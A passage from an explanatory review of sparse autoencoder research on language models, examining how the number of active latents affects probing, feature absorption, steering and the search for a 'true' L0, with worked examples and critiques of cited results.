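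Their last measure, ablation sparsity, tests how few of the model's outputs change when one latent is switched off. At each of 16 positions, the researchers record how much the score of every token in the vocabulary changes. If the changes are Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on, the effective number of changed scores is

(Σ|Δᵢ|)² / ΣΔᵢ²

If m scores change by the same amount and the rest don't change, this measure equals m. Halving every change doesn't affect it, so an SAE can't do better merely by having weaker latents. Removing a latent affected 10% to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the activation vector. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even 10% of the scores over 16 positions is about 80,000. Removing a latent affected fewer scores as k rose, until the trend reversed at k = 512.

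Narrow effects are desirable only if real features have them. Latents that adjust the model's confidence, like the entropy latents found in Gemma 2 2B, change nearly every score, so they would fail this test even if the model uses them.

Both the probe score and ablation sparsity therefore got worse before k reached d, in the range where SAEs learn dense solutions. In a test that combined explanation and prediction, Gao and colleagues also replaced each latent's value with one predicted from its token patterns, ran the decoder, and measured the language model's loss. Larger dictionaries and smaller k gave the lowest loss. A low k thus preserved more of the behaviour that simple patterns can explain, but less of the behaviour overall.

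### Probes on many latents

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probing on a larger scale, with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, the researchers picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They mainly used the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

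Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes worked better with a higher L0 and that dictionary size made almost no difference. They report no peak in performance, and they used the highest available L0 at each of three widths for most of the study. But Karvonen and colleagues found that moderate L0 values sometimes did best on sparse probing. The exception was ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents, which had the best scores of all for one-latent probes at an L0 above 200.

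The two studies set up their probes differently, which could explain the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues use only the last token of each text. If an SAE has an L0 of 20, a probe on 128 of its latents gets at most about 20 nonzero values on a typical text, and raising L0 gives it more. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent over up to 128 tokens, across which many more latents fire than on a single token, and they focus on probes that use a single latent, so a higher L0 should help less.

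Noise could also account for some of the difference. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each *SAEBench* test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On the original one-latent probing test, which uses five datasets, two SAEs must differ in accuracy by at least 0.035 to be distinguished by a single run of each. On a newer version with the 113 tasks, a difference of 0.004 is enough. Karvonen and colleagues say their probing scores fell within a narrow range, so a peak at moderate L0 is weak evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use probing curves to search for a correct L0.

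Even the best SAE probes were not very useful in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with ordinary methods that use the whole activation vector, such as logistic regression. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, as a practitioner would. Adding SAE probes to the choices slightly lowered average performance, and it gave no meaningful gain when training data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. Raising L0 improves SAE probes, but someone who only wants an accurate classifier does not need an SAE.

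### Descriptions and separate concepts

Researchers now usually test explanations of latents with language models instead of token patterns. In *SAEBench*, a model describes a latent based on texts that activate it, and a judge uses the description to predict which of 14 new texts activate the latent. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often gave better scores. Ten of the 14 texts are random, so a judge that always answers "no" would be right about 71% of the time for a rarely active latent. The score is an unweighted average over latents, so the few dense latents barely affect it.

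Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs had description scores only slightly below those of SAEs trained on the real model, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found with shuffled weights.

SAEs with a higher L0 do better on tests of whether they separate concepts. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, it moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most relevant to one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse. Scores on both tests were best above an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent. Scores on Spurious Correlation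 Removal (SCR), which removes latents for a misleading cue, such as gender when classifying professions, were best at a moderate L0.

Chanin's results undermine two of these findings. He tracked BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or 100 active latents through 1.5 billion tokens of training. When the tests removed 500 latents, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR also fell on two of the four SAEs when only ten latents were removed. With 50 latents removed, the average TPP score was 0.094, but a single run could distinguish two SAEs only if their scores differed by at least 0.083. Neither score is therefore a sound basis for choosing an L0.

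RAVEL's main score was far more stable, so it provides most of the evidence for an L0 above 400. But in this test, Karvonen and colleagues replace the original activation with the SAE's altered reconstruction, without adding the reconstruction error back. A higher L0 could therefore raise the score by improving reconstruction, even if it does not separate the concepts any better.

### Feature absorption

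A low L0 has a more specific drawback, called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example, from a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. One latent fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent fires on variants of "short", and its decoder direction includes a small component of the "starts with S" direction.

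The S component of the "short" latent's direction helps the model name the word's first letter. It is about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so the two contribute similar amounts. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the researchers had removed the S component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model still represents the S in "short", but the latent that seems to stand for it does not fire.

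Absorption happens because it reduces the number of active latents. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂ of length 1, and that the activation on the token "short" is f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents to reconstruct it, each with a value of 1. If the second latent instead points along f₁ + f₂, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, with a value of √2. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption reduces L0 on this token from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

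Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The latents for the two features that stayed independent were unaffected.

Since both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, any penalty above zero favours absorption. Lowering the penalty raises L0 and reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Under TopK, absorption frees one of the k places for another latent, but an extra place helps less when k is already large. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption decreased as L0 rose in trained SAEs.

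Their absorption score is the share of the SAE's representation of a first letter that comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter, averaged over tokens. On "short", the main latent is off, so the score would be 1 if the "short" latent supplied the whole representation of "s". Absorption got worse with dictionary size in every kind of SAE they trained, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A wider dictionary has more room for latents that stand for single words, and each of these can absorb a general feature.

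The absorption score is computed only on tokens that start with the letter in question, so it ignores false alarms. An "S" latent that fired on every token would show no absorption. *A is for Absorption* measured both false alarms and missed words in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. At low L0, the letter latents had high precision but low recall, because they missed many words. At high L0, they caught most words but also fired on many that start with other letters. The F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

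Chanin and colleagues warn against reading these ranges as the best L0 in general, because the results varied from letter to letter. The latents did not match an ordinary linear classifier at any L0. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested and concluded that changing L0 or the dictionary size is not enough to fix it. Absorption is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one latent to catch every case of something, such as deceptive behaviour in a language model.

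### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce absorption by changing the training loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method. It picks several dictionary sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < n and requires the first m latents to reconstruct the input on their own for each size m:

x̂ₘ = b + z₁D₁ + … + zₘDₘ, loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

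The latents' values are the same in every sum. The sizes can stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent and the next one contains both latents. With absorption, the S latent is off on "short", so the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the S latent fires, that error falls to 1, and the larger dictionary can still reconstruct the input perfectly. The loss now pushes the S latent to fire on every word that starts with S. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that this training encourages early latents to represent general features and later ones to specialise.

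The main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs is worse reconstruction, since their early latents have to be useful by themselves as well as in combination. At an L0 below 100, they came fifth on loss recovered among the seven kinds of SAE that Karvonen and colleagues compared. But they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than the others.

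Some of these advantages are doubtful. Two of the five tests are the ones that failed Chanin's checks, and the advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. On probing, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE and found that newer ones, including Matryoshka, did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not ensure that an SAE learns the same latents in every training run or at every sparsity level. Reduced absorption remains the best reason to use Matryoshka SAEs, and it reduces the drawbacks of a low L0 for people who want short lists of active latents.

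### Steering

L0 seems to be a poor predictor of how well an SAE works for steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used latents to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass its safety training. It compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer with different sparsity levels. Neither L0 nor reconstruction error consistently predicted how well an SAE balanced safety against usefulness. The paper suggests that having latents for the relevant directions matters more.

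Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also report evidence that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, contrary to an earlier study. SAEs had previously done worse than simple methods on the AxBench benchmark. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples to choose and label latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. The choice of latent may therefore matter more for steering than the number of active latents.

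Some sparsity seems to help. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty with an otherwise identical one trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks values but rarely makes them exactly zero. Both could steer towards a chosen class of text, but the L1 version caused less movement relative to the other classes in all three models tested. This supports using sparse rather than dense latents, but doesn't show which L0 is best.

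### Reading explanations and training probes

The table lists where each measure was best.

| Measure | Study and model | L0 tested | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 20–1,000 | high end |
| Token-pattern explanations | Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | up to 512 | low end |
| Language-model descriptions | Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 20–1,000 | often low |
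| Best single latent on 61 tasks | Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | up to 512 | in between |
| Narrow effects on outputs | Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | up to 512 | high, but below 512 |
| Probes on 113 tasks | Kantamneni and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope's range | highest available |
| First-letter latents (F1) | Chanin and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope's range | 25–50 in early layers, 50–100 in later ones |
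| Low absorption | Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 20–1,000 | high |
| RAVEL | Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 20–1,000 | above 400 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 13 SAEs | no consistent trend |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. But the best L0 for one task can be a poor one for another, and few people need an SAE that does moderately well on everything.

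Someone who relies on explanations has to read one for every active latent. At an L0 of 32, a ten-word sentence produces more than 300 activations, and at 320 it produces over 3,000, many of them weak and hard to describe. A low L0 makes the reading manageable, but because of absorption, an inactive latent doesn't prove that its concept is absent. For example, a latent for words starting with S can stay inactive on "short" because the "short" latent also encodes the first letter.

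For a probe, a higher L0 mostly means more information to choose from. Training picks out the useful latents from hundreds of others, so no one has to read through the list, and the latents don't need good descriptions. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, the best single latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but a reader would have passed over it because its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

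Another latent was accurately described as responding to mentions of living rooms, and it identified the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC above 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. A reader would have trusted this latent, just as someone who had tested a probe only on English would have trusted the probe. One therefore has to test a latent or a probe on the kind of text where it will be used before relying on it, whatever the SAE's L0.

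## Is there a correct number of active latents?

If the best L0 depends on the task, L0 looks like a matter of preference, and most work on SAEs has treated it as one. Researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with the lower curve. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a blog post that accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, describes two assumptions behind these plots. One is that better reconstruction at the same L0 means a better SAE. The other is that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other, because lowering it makes fewer latents fire without changing their directions.

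In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject both assumptions. They argue that there is a true L0, the average number of features present per input, and that an SAE trained with a different L0 learns wrong directions. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so their clearest evidence comes from synthetic data in which they chose the features.

### Five features, 1.8 places

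The smallest experiment uses the five features described earlier, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The features are perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Feature 0 tends to appear with each of the other four, which are independent of one another.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When feature 0 tended to occur with features 1 to 4, the latents for those four features each acquired a positive component of feature 0, but none of one another. When feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, the same latents acquired a negative component of it. The latents did not mix features when the features were uncorrelated.

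The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. When L0 was below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. Letting the features overlap slightly, as they do in superposition, made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

Negative components could be a problem in language models because most concepts are unrelated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a French poetry latent with a small negative "Harry Potter" component. They suspect that such components help explain why steering with SAEs often works poorly, since the reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything in the model. But the comparison of 13 Gemma Scope SAEs on jailbreaks found no consistent link between L0 and steering, so a low L0 is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

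### Fifty features, and the error of a correct dictionary

A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features and a true L0 of 11. The SAEs had 50 latents, one for each feature. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the most distorted. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

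The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE whose latents match the true features exactly, and its error was 4.88 when limited to 5 active latents. The correct dictionary would therefore look much worse than the distorted one on a plot of error against L0, and the same was true at every L0 below 11.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for the correct dictionary. It can represent only 5 of the 11 features active on an average input, so it misses 6. The features have an average strength of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and BatchTopK drops the weakest, so each missed feature adds about 0.8 to the squared error, and all 6 add about 4.8. (The agreement also supports the stated true L0 of 11. The published firing probabilities fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05 and add up to only 9.9, so they are probably slightly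 too low.) The trained SAE reduces the loss by using each active latent to represent some of the missed features as well.

Comparisons of reconstruction error can still be meaningful above the true L0, where the correct dictionary can use enough latents to represent every active feature and a distorted one has no advantage. But researchers comparing SAEs on a language model don't know whether the L0 they chose is above or below the true L0.

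Starting with too high an L0 does less harm than starting too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two more SAEs in which L0 moved gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 steps and stayed there for the last 5,000. The one that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. They suggest that training actively optimises the mixtures of features that form at low L0, which makes them hard to undo, but doesn't reinforce those that form at high L0. More than 5,000 steps at the right L0 might have corrected more of the latents.

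JumpReLU SAEs also learned the features best at an L0 of about 11, and they often settled there without a target L0, over a wide range of penalty coefficients. This is probably because the features in this data are either absent or present with a strength of about 1, so any threshold in the gap between the two gives the same count. A language model whose features range continuously from faint to strong would have no such gap, so a JumpReLU SAE trained on it might not settle at the true L0.

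### Why training prefers mixtures

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove the effect for two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can fire on any input. Each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and the SAE has no offsets. In their numerical example, f₁ appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. Each feature has a strength of 1 when present.

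If each latent points along one feature, then when both features are present the SAE can represent only one of them, and the squared error is 1. If the first latent instead points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, the SAE reconstructs the part of the input along this direction and loses the perpendicular part.

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with separate latents | Error with the mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
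| f₁ alone | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on every input where it fires, but it avoids the large error when both features are present. The best mixture of this kind combines 0.62 parts f₁ with 0.38 parts f₂ and has an average error of 0.153.

The example keeps the second latent fixed along f₂, even though f₂ never occurs alone. If that latent could move too, the SAE could reach zero error through feature absorption, with the second latent pointing along f₁ + f₂. The example proves that separate latents are not the best solution when L0 is too low, but the mixture in the table isn't either.

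### Where the general theorem and the experiments disagree

A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and an ordinary TopK SAE, again with no offsets and with shared encoder and decoder directions. It starts from the correct dictionary and tilts latent i slightly towards feature j:

Dᵢ = (fᵢ + εfⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

What matters is the set of inputs on which latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j misses out on a place in the top k. If the features' strengths are mᵢ and mⱼ, the error from these two features is

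(mᵢε − mⱼ)² / (1 + ε²)

With no tilt, this is mⱼ², the whole of the missing feature. For a small ε, it falls by about 2mᵢmⱼε, because latent i now supplies a little of what is missing. On all other inputs, the tilt either makes no difference or raises the error only in proportion to ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. If the critical inputs make up a share P(A) of the data, the slope of the average error at ε = 0 is

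−2 · P(A) · (average of mᵢmⱼ on those inputs)

The strengths are positive, so this slope is always negative. The theorem therefore predicts that latent i will gain a positive component of feature j if the two features sometimes compete for a place, whether or not they are correlated.

In the experiments, however, the latents for features 1 to 4 did not mix, even though these features often occurred together by chance. Uncorrelated features produced no mixing, and anti-correlated features produced negative mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that correlation determines the sign of the average of mᵢmⱼ, so anti-correlated features tilt the latent in the opposite direction. That can't be right, because these products are positive and so is their average.

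The missing offsets may explain the difference. This is an inference from the equations; Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report it. Suppose that feature j is present on 40% of inputs with strength 1 and has no latent of its own. An SAE with an offset b can add 0.4fⱼ to every reconstruction, which is right on average. Latent i then only has to correct this average for the inputs on which it fires. If the features are independent, feature j is also present on 40% of those inputs, so no correction is needed. If feature i is equally common and the correlation is 0.4, the share is 64% and the best correction is +0.24fⱼ. If the correlation is −0.4, the share is 16% and the best correction is −0.24fⱼ. These signs match the experimental results. A simple test would be to train the five-feature SAE without offsets on uncorrelated features, where positive mixing should appear if this explanation is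 right.

The theorem also applies whenever some inputs contain more than k features, which is a broader condition than the paper's summary of it, any k below the true L0. If the five features were independent, 32% of inputs would contain more than two, so training would push a TopK SAE with k = 2 to mix features even though k equals the true L0. BatchTopK avoids nearly all of this pressure because it can use fewer latents on inputs with fewer features and more on the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test ordinary TopK but expect their results to apply to it. However, their theorem suggests that TopK would need a higher k, which would be too high for inputs with fewer features.

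### Looking for the right L0 in the decoder

In a language model, one can't compare latents with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead compare the latents with one another. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions become more alike, so they compute the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = (2 / n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ﹤ⱼ |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)|

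If the true features are perpendicular and every latent also contains 0.2 units of one shared feature, each pair of latents has a similarity of 0.2² = 0.04, whereas correct latents would have a similarity of zero. In the 50-feature data, c_dec, the average similarity across pairs of latents, was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 even when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features in 40 dimensions, which forces them to overlap.

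In a language model, c_dec barely changes when small groups of related latents mix, because it averages over all pairs of latents. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so if every latent had a similarity of 0.3 with ten others, c_dec would rise by less than 0.0001. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, and a feature that leaks into most latents can raise c_dec noticeably above that. A low c_dec is therefore evidence against widespread mixing of common features, but it is weak evidence against mixing between, for example, two names for the same city.

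The correct dictionary may not have the lowest c_dec either. If a model represents related concepts in similar directions, an accurate SAE should reproduce those similarities.

### An elbow near 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens and three random starts for each L0. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, c_dec was high at low L0, then fell to a long, shallow stretch with no clear minimum.

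In both models, c_dec rises steeply below an elbow at an L0 of about 200. Sparse probing on more than 100 tasks worked best near the elbow. This agreement is the best evidence that c_dec measures something useful in real models, because c_dec is computed without the human labels that the probing tasks use.

At layer 12 of Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU after 1 billion tokens of training. The minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. From these results, they put the correct L0 for this layer at 200 to 250. Most released SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks.

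A wrong L0 seems to do far less harm in real SAEs than in the toy experiments. In the five-feature data, setting L0 just 15% too low brought the latents close to being unrecognisable. Across all the SAEs at layer 12, with L0 values up to about 3,000, the F1 scores on sparse probing vary by less than 0.1. An SAE with an L0 of 50 may well have flawed latents, but the toy experiments would be a poor guide to how flawed they are.

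Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say c_dec is more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding an exact optimum. They recommend combining it with probing where labelled data exists. c_dec may be most useful for models of proteins or chemistry, where researchers often lack labelled tasks for testing an SAE.

Using c_dec still requires training a series of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 during a single training run. Their procedure starts with a high L0, changes it slightly every 100 steps, and uses the resulting change in c_dec to decide whether to raise or lower L0 next. It worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the c_dec curve is almost flat above the elbow, c_dec responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, and letting L0 fall too low even briefly can do lasting damage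 to the SAE.

### Too high for some latents, too low for others

A single L0 may be too high and too low at the same time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for this at layer 12 of Gemma by projecting activations onto the decoder directions and plotting the sizes of the projections. A latent that represents one rare feature should have a projection near zero on most inputs, while one that mixes many features should have larger positive and negative projections.

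The projections were widely spread at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much less spread out at 200. At 750, the peak around zero was even narrower than at 200, but there was also a large second group of projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that raising L0 to 750 made some latents cleaner while others began to mix features.

BatchTopK applies the same cutoff to every latent, but there is no reason every feature should need the same one. A cutoff low enough to detect a faint feature also lets through interference on the latent for a stronger feature. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why its SAEs kept doing well on probing at a high L0, where BatchTopK SAEs got worse.

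If this interpretation is right, each latent needs to fire at the correct rate, and L0 only summarizes those rates. An SAE with the right L0 could still have half its latents firing too often and the other half too rarely.

### A test with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a larger and more realistic test. Its 16,384 features overlap in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are present per sample. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" occurs only with a more general one such as "animal" and never with an alternative such as "bird". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starts for each.

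No L0 gave perfect latents. The researchers matched each latent to the feature it resembled most and scored it as a detector of that feature. At higher L0, the latents missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms, the same trade-off that *A is for Absorption* found for first-letter features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1 score, about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained on labelled data reached 0.97, so the data contained enough information for better detection.

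Most kinds of SAE did well at an L0 of 25 rather than 34, probably because they had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. In the 50-feature experiment, SAEs with 25 latents had the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present in an average input. Even then, the latents mixed in some of the features that had no latent of their own. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of 17 to 23 for *SynthSAEBench*, where the 4,096 most common features account for between half and two-thirds of the 34 features present in an average input, depending on how one scales the published frequency curve.

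Besides mixing features, a low L0 left many latents almost unused here. At an L0 of 15, many latents in the BatchTopK SAEs, and even more in the Matryoshka SAEs, never fired in a test on a million samples, despite an extra loss meant to revive them. They still fired occasionally on more data. These rarely used latents may partly explain the drop in quality at low L0, and the same could be true of SAEs on language models. Researchers who see poor results at a low L0 should count the dead latents before attributing the results to feature mixing.

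The benchmark gives further evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, the reconstruction of these SAEs improved further, but their latents matched the true features less well. The SAEs seem to have been fitting the accidental overlaps.

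### Does a language model have a true L0?

The synthetic results depend on there being a definite list of features, each either present or absent. Language models may instead represent an endless series of ever rarer features, from "animal" down to a single street in a small town. Any count would then depend on how rare a feature can be and still be included.

Even if the list of possible features is endless, the number per token can be finite, because L0 concerns only the features that are present together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) contains a theorem with a similar structure, which shows that data can determine its features even when their total number is unknown, if the number in each data point is limited.

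Whether the average number of features present in an input has a limit depends on how quickly features become rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls faster than 1/i, the average levels off as rarer features are included. If it falls more slowly, the average keeps growing. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 for latents, both slower than 1/i. If features followed these slopes indefinitely, which is far from certain, including ten times as many would raise the true L0 by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7.

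Variation in feature strength raises a similar difficulty. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features in *SynthSAEBench* vary widely in strength, every kind of SAE detected them less accurately, because a faint feature looks the same as interference from other features. The true L0 was still well defined because the researchers knew which features they had switched on. In a language model, a feature at 1% of its usual strength might have no effect on anything the model does, and whether to count it would be a matter of convention.

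Features may also not be straight directions. The days of the week, for example, form a ring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they considered only linear features, but they argue in *SynthSAEBench* that non-linear features cannot be the whole problem, because SAEs fail even when every feature is linear. That failure is a good reason to improve SAEs, but it doesn't help establish a true L0. Whether an SAE covers a ring with 7 latents or 70, one or several could be active for a given day, and neither count would be the correct one.

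The dependence on width is less serious if we don't expect each model to have a single correct L0. The narrow SAEs in the 50-feature data still had a best L0, but it was lower. All the language-model experiments used 32,768 latents, so an L0 of 200 may be wrong for an SAE with 4,096 latents or a million. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the correct L0 also depends on the training data, since a model presumably represents different numbers of features on poetry and on computer code.

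The evidence from real models comes from three layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama-3.2-1B, both small by current standards. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test every layer because training dozens of SAEs for each was too expensive, but they say they have no reason to expect other layers to behave differently. It is encouraging that the elbow is at about 200 in two models from different companies. However, this could also reflect something the SAEs have in common, such as their width, instead of the number of features in the models.

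### When the right number is not enough

Even with the correct dictionary and the correct L0, the set of active latents may not be unique. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can activate different latents and produce the same reconstruction, while each activates at most k latents. For example, a dictionary in the plane could have two latents along the axes and two along the diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The point (3, 1) is 3 times the first axis latent plus 1 times the second, and also 2√2 times the first diagonal latent plus √2 times the second. Both sums are exact and use two latents.

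Mathematicians have shown when this cannot happen. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a theorem by Donoho and Elad from 2003, which guarantees that a description is unique if it uses fewer than

½(1 + 1/μ)

entries, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. In *SynthSAEBench*, an average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so μ is at least that. The guarantee then covers at most 3 active features, far fewer than the 34 present in an average sample. The theorem allows for the worst possible case, so a description with 34 features might still be unique, but nothing guarantees it.

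Guaranteeing that training will find the right features is also hard. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder fully recovers the true features if it has enough latents, the feature directions meet some conditions, and the features are so rare that almost no input contains more than one. A token like "Canada" probably involves several features at once, so it is well outside that case.

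### The shortest description

A different criterion sets aside the question of which features are real and asks which SAE describes activations most briefly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the decoder. The sender has to say which latents are active and what their values are. If each value takes B bits, the length of the message is at most about

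L0 · (B + log₂ n)

since log₂ n bits are enough to pick out one latent from n. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but keeping the same reconstruction error then requires a wider dictionary, which makes each latent more expensive to name. The minimum description length (MDL) principle favours the SAE with the shortest message among those that reconstruct equally well.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, the message takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and give its message length as 13,993 bits. They get that figure by multiplying the two terms in the brackets, but the formula adds them, which gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. The message is therefore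 only 1.4 times as long as the ordinary SAE's, rather than ten times. They point out that the comparison is also uneven, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact.

One test of the idea used MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, to compare SAEs that had the same reconstruction error but different widths and L0 values. The latents looked like whole digits when few were active and the dictionary was wide, and like small fragments when many were active and the dictionary was narrow. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is appealing, but it rests on judging pictures of latents for one simple data set.

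MDL can also discourage the combined latents that a sparsity penalty rewards, such as the one for "blue square". Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three, for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-latent version always has the lower L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare the two by adding up the entropy of each latent's on-off pattern, which is the average number of bits needed to send that pattern.

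| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5% of inputs (correlated) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

When features A and B are independent, the version with separate latents has a slightly shorter description. When they are correlated, the version with a combined latent has the shorter description, even if the network represents A and B separately. Choosing by minimum description length (MDL) therefore gives an efficient code, but the features in that code may not be the network's own.

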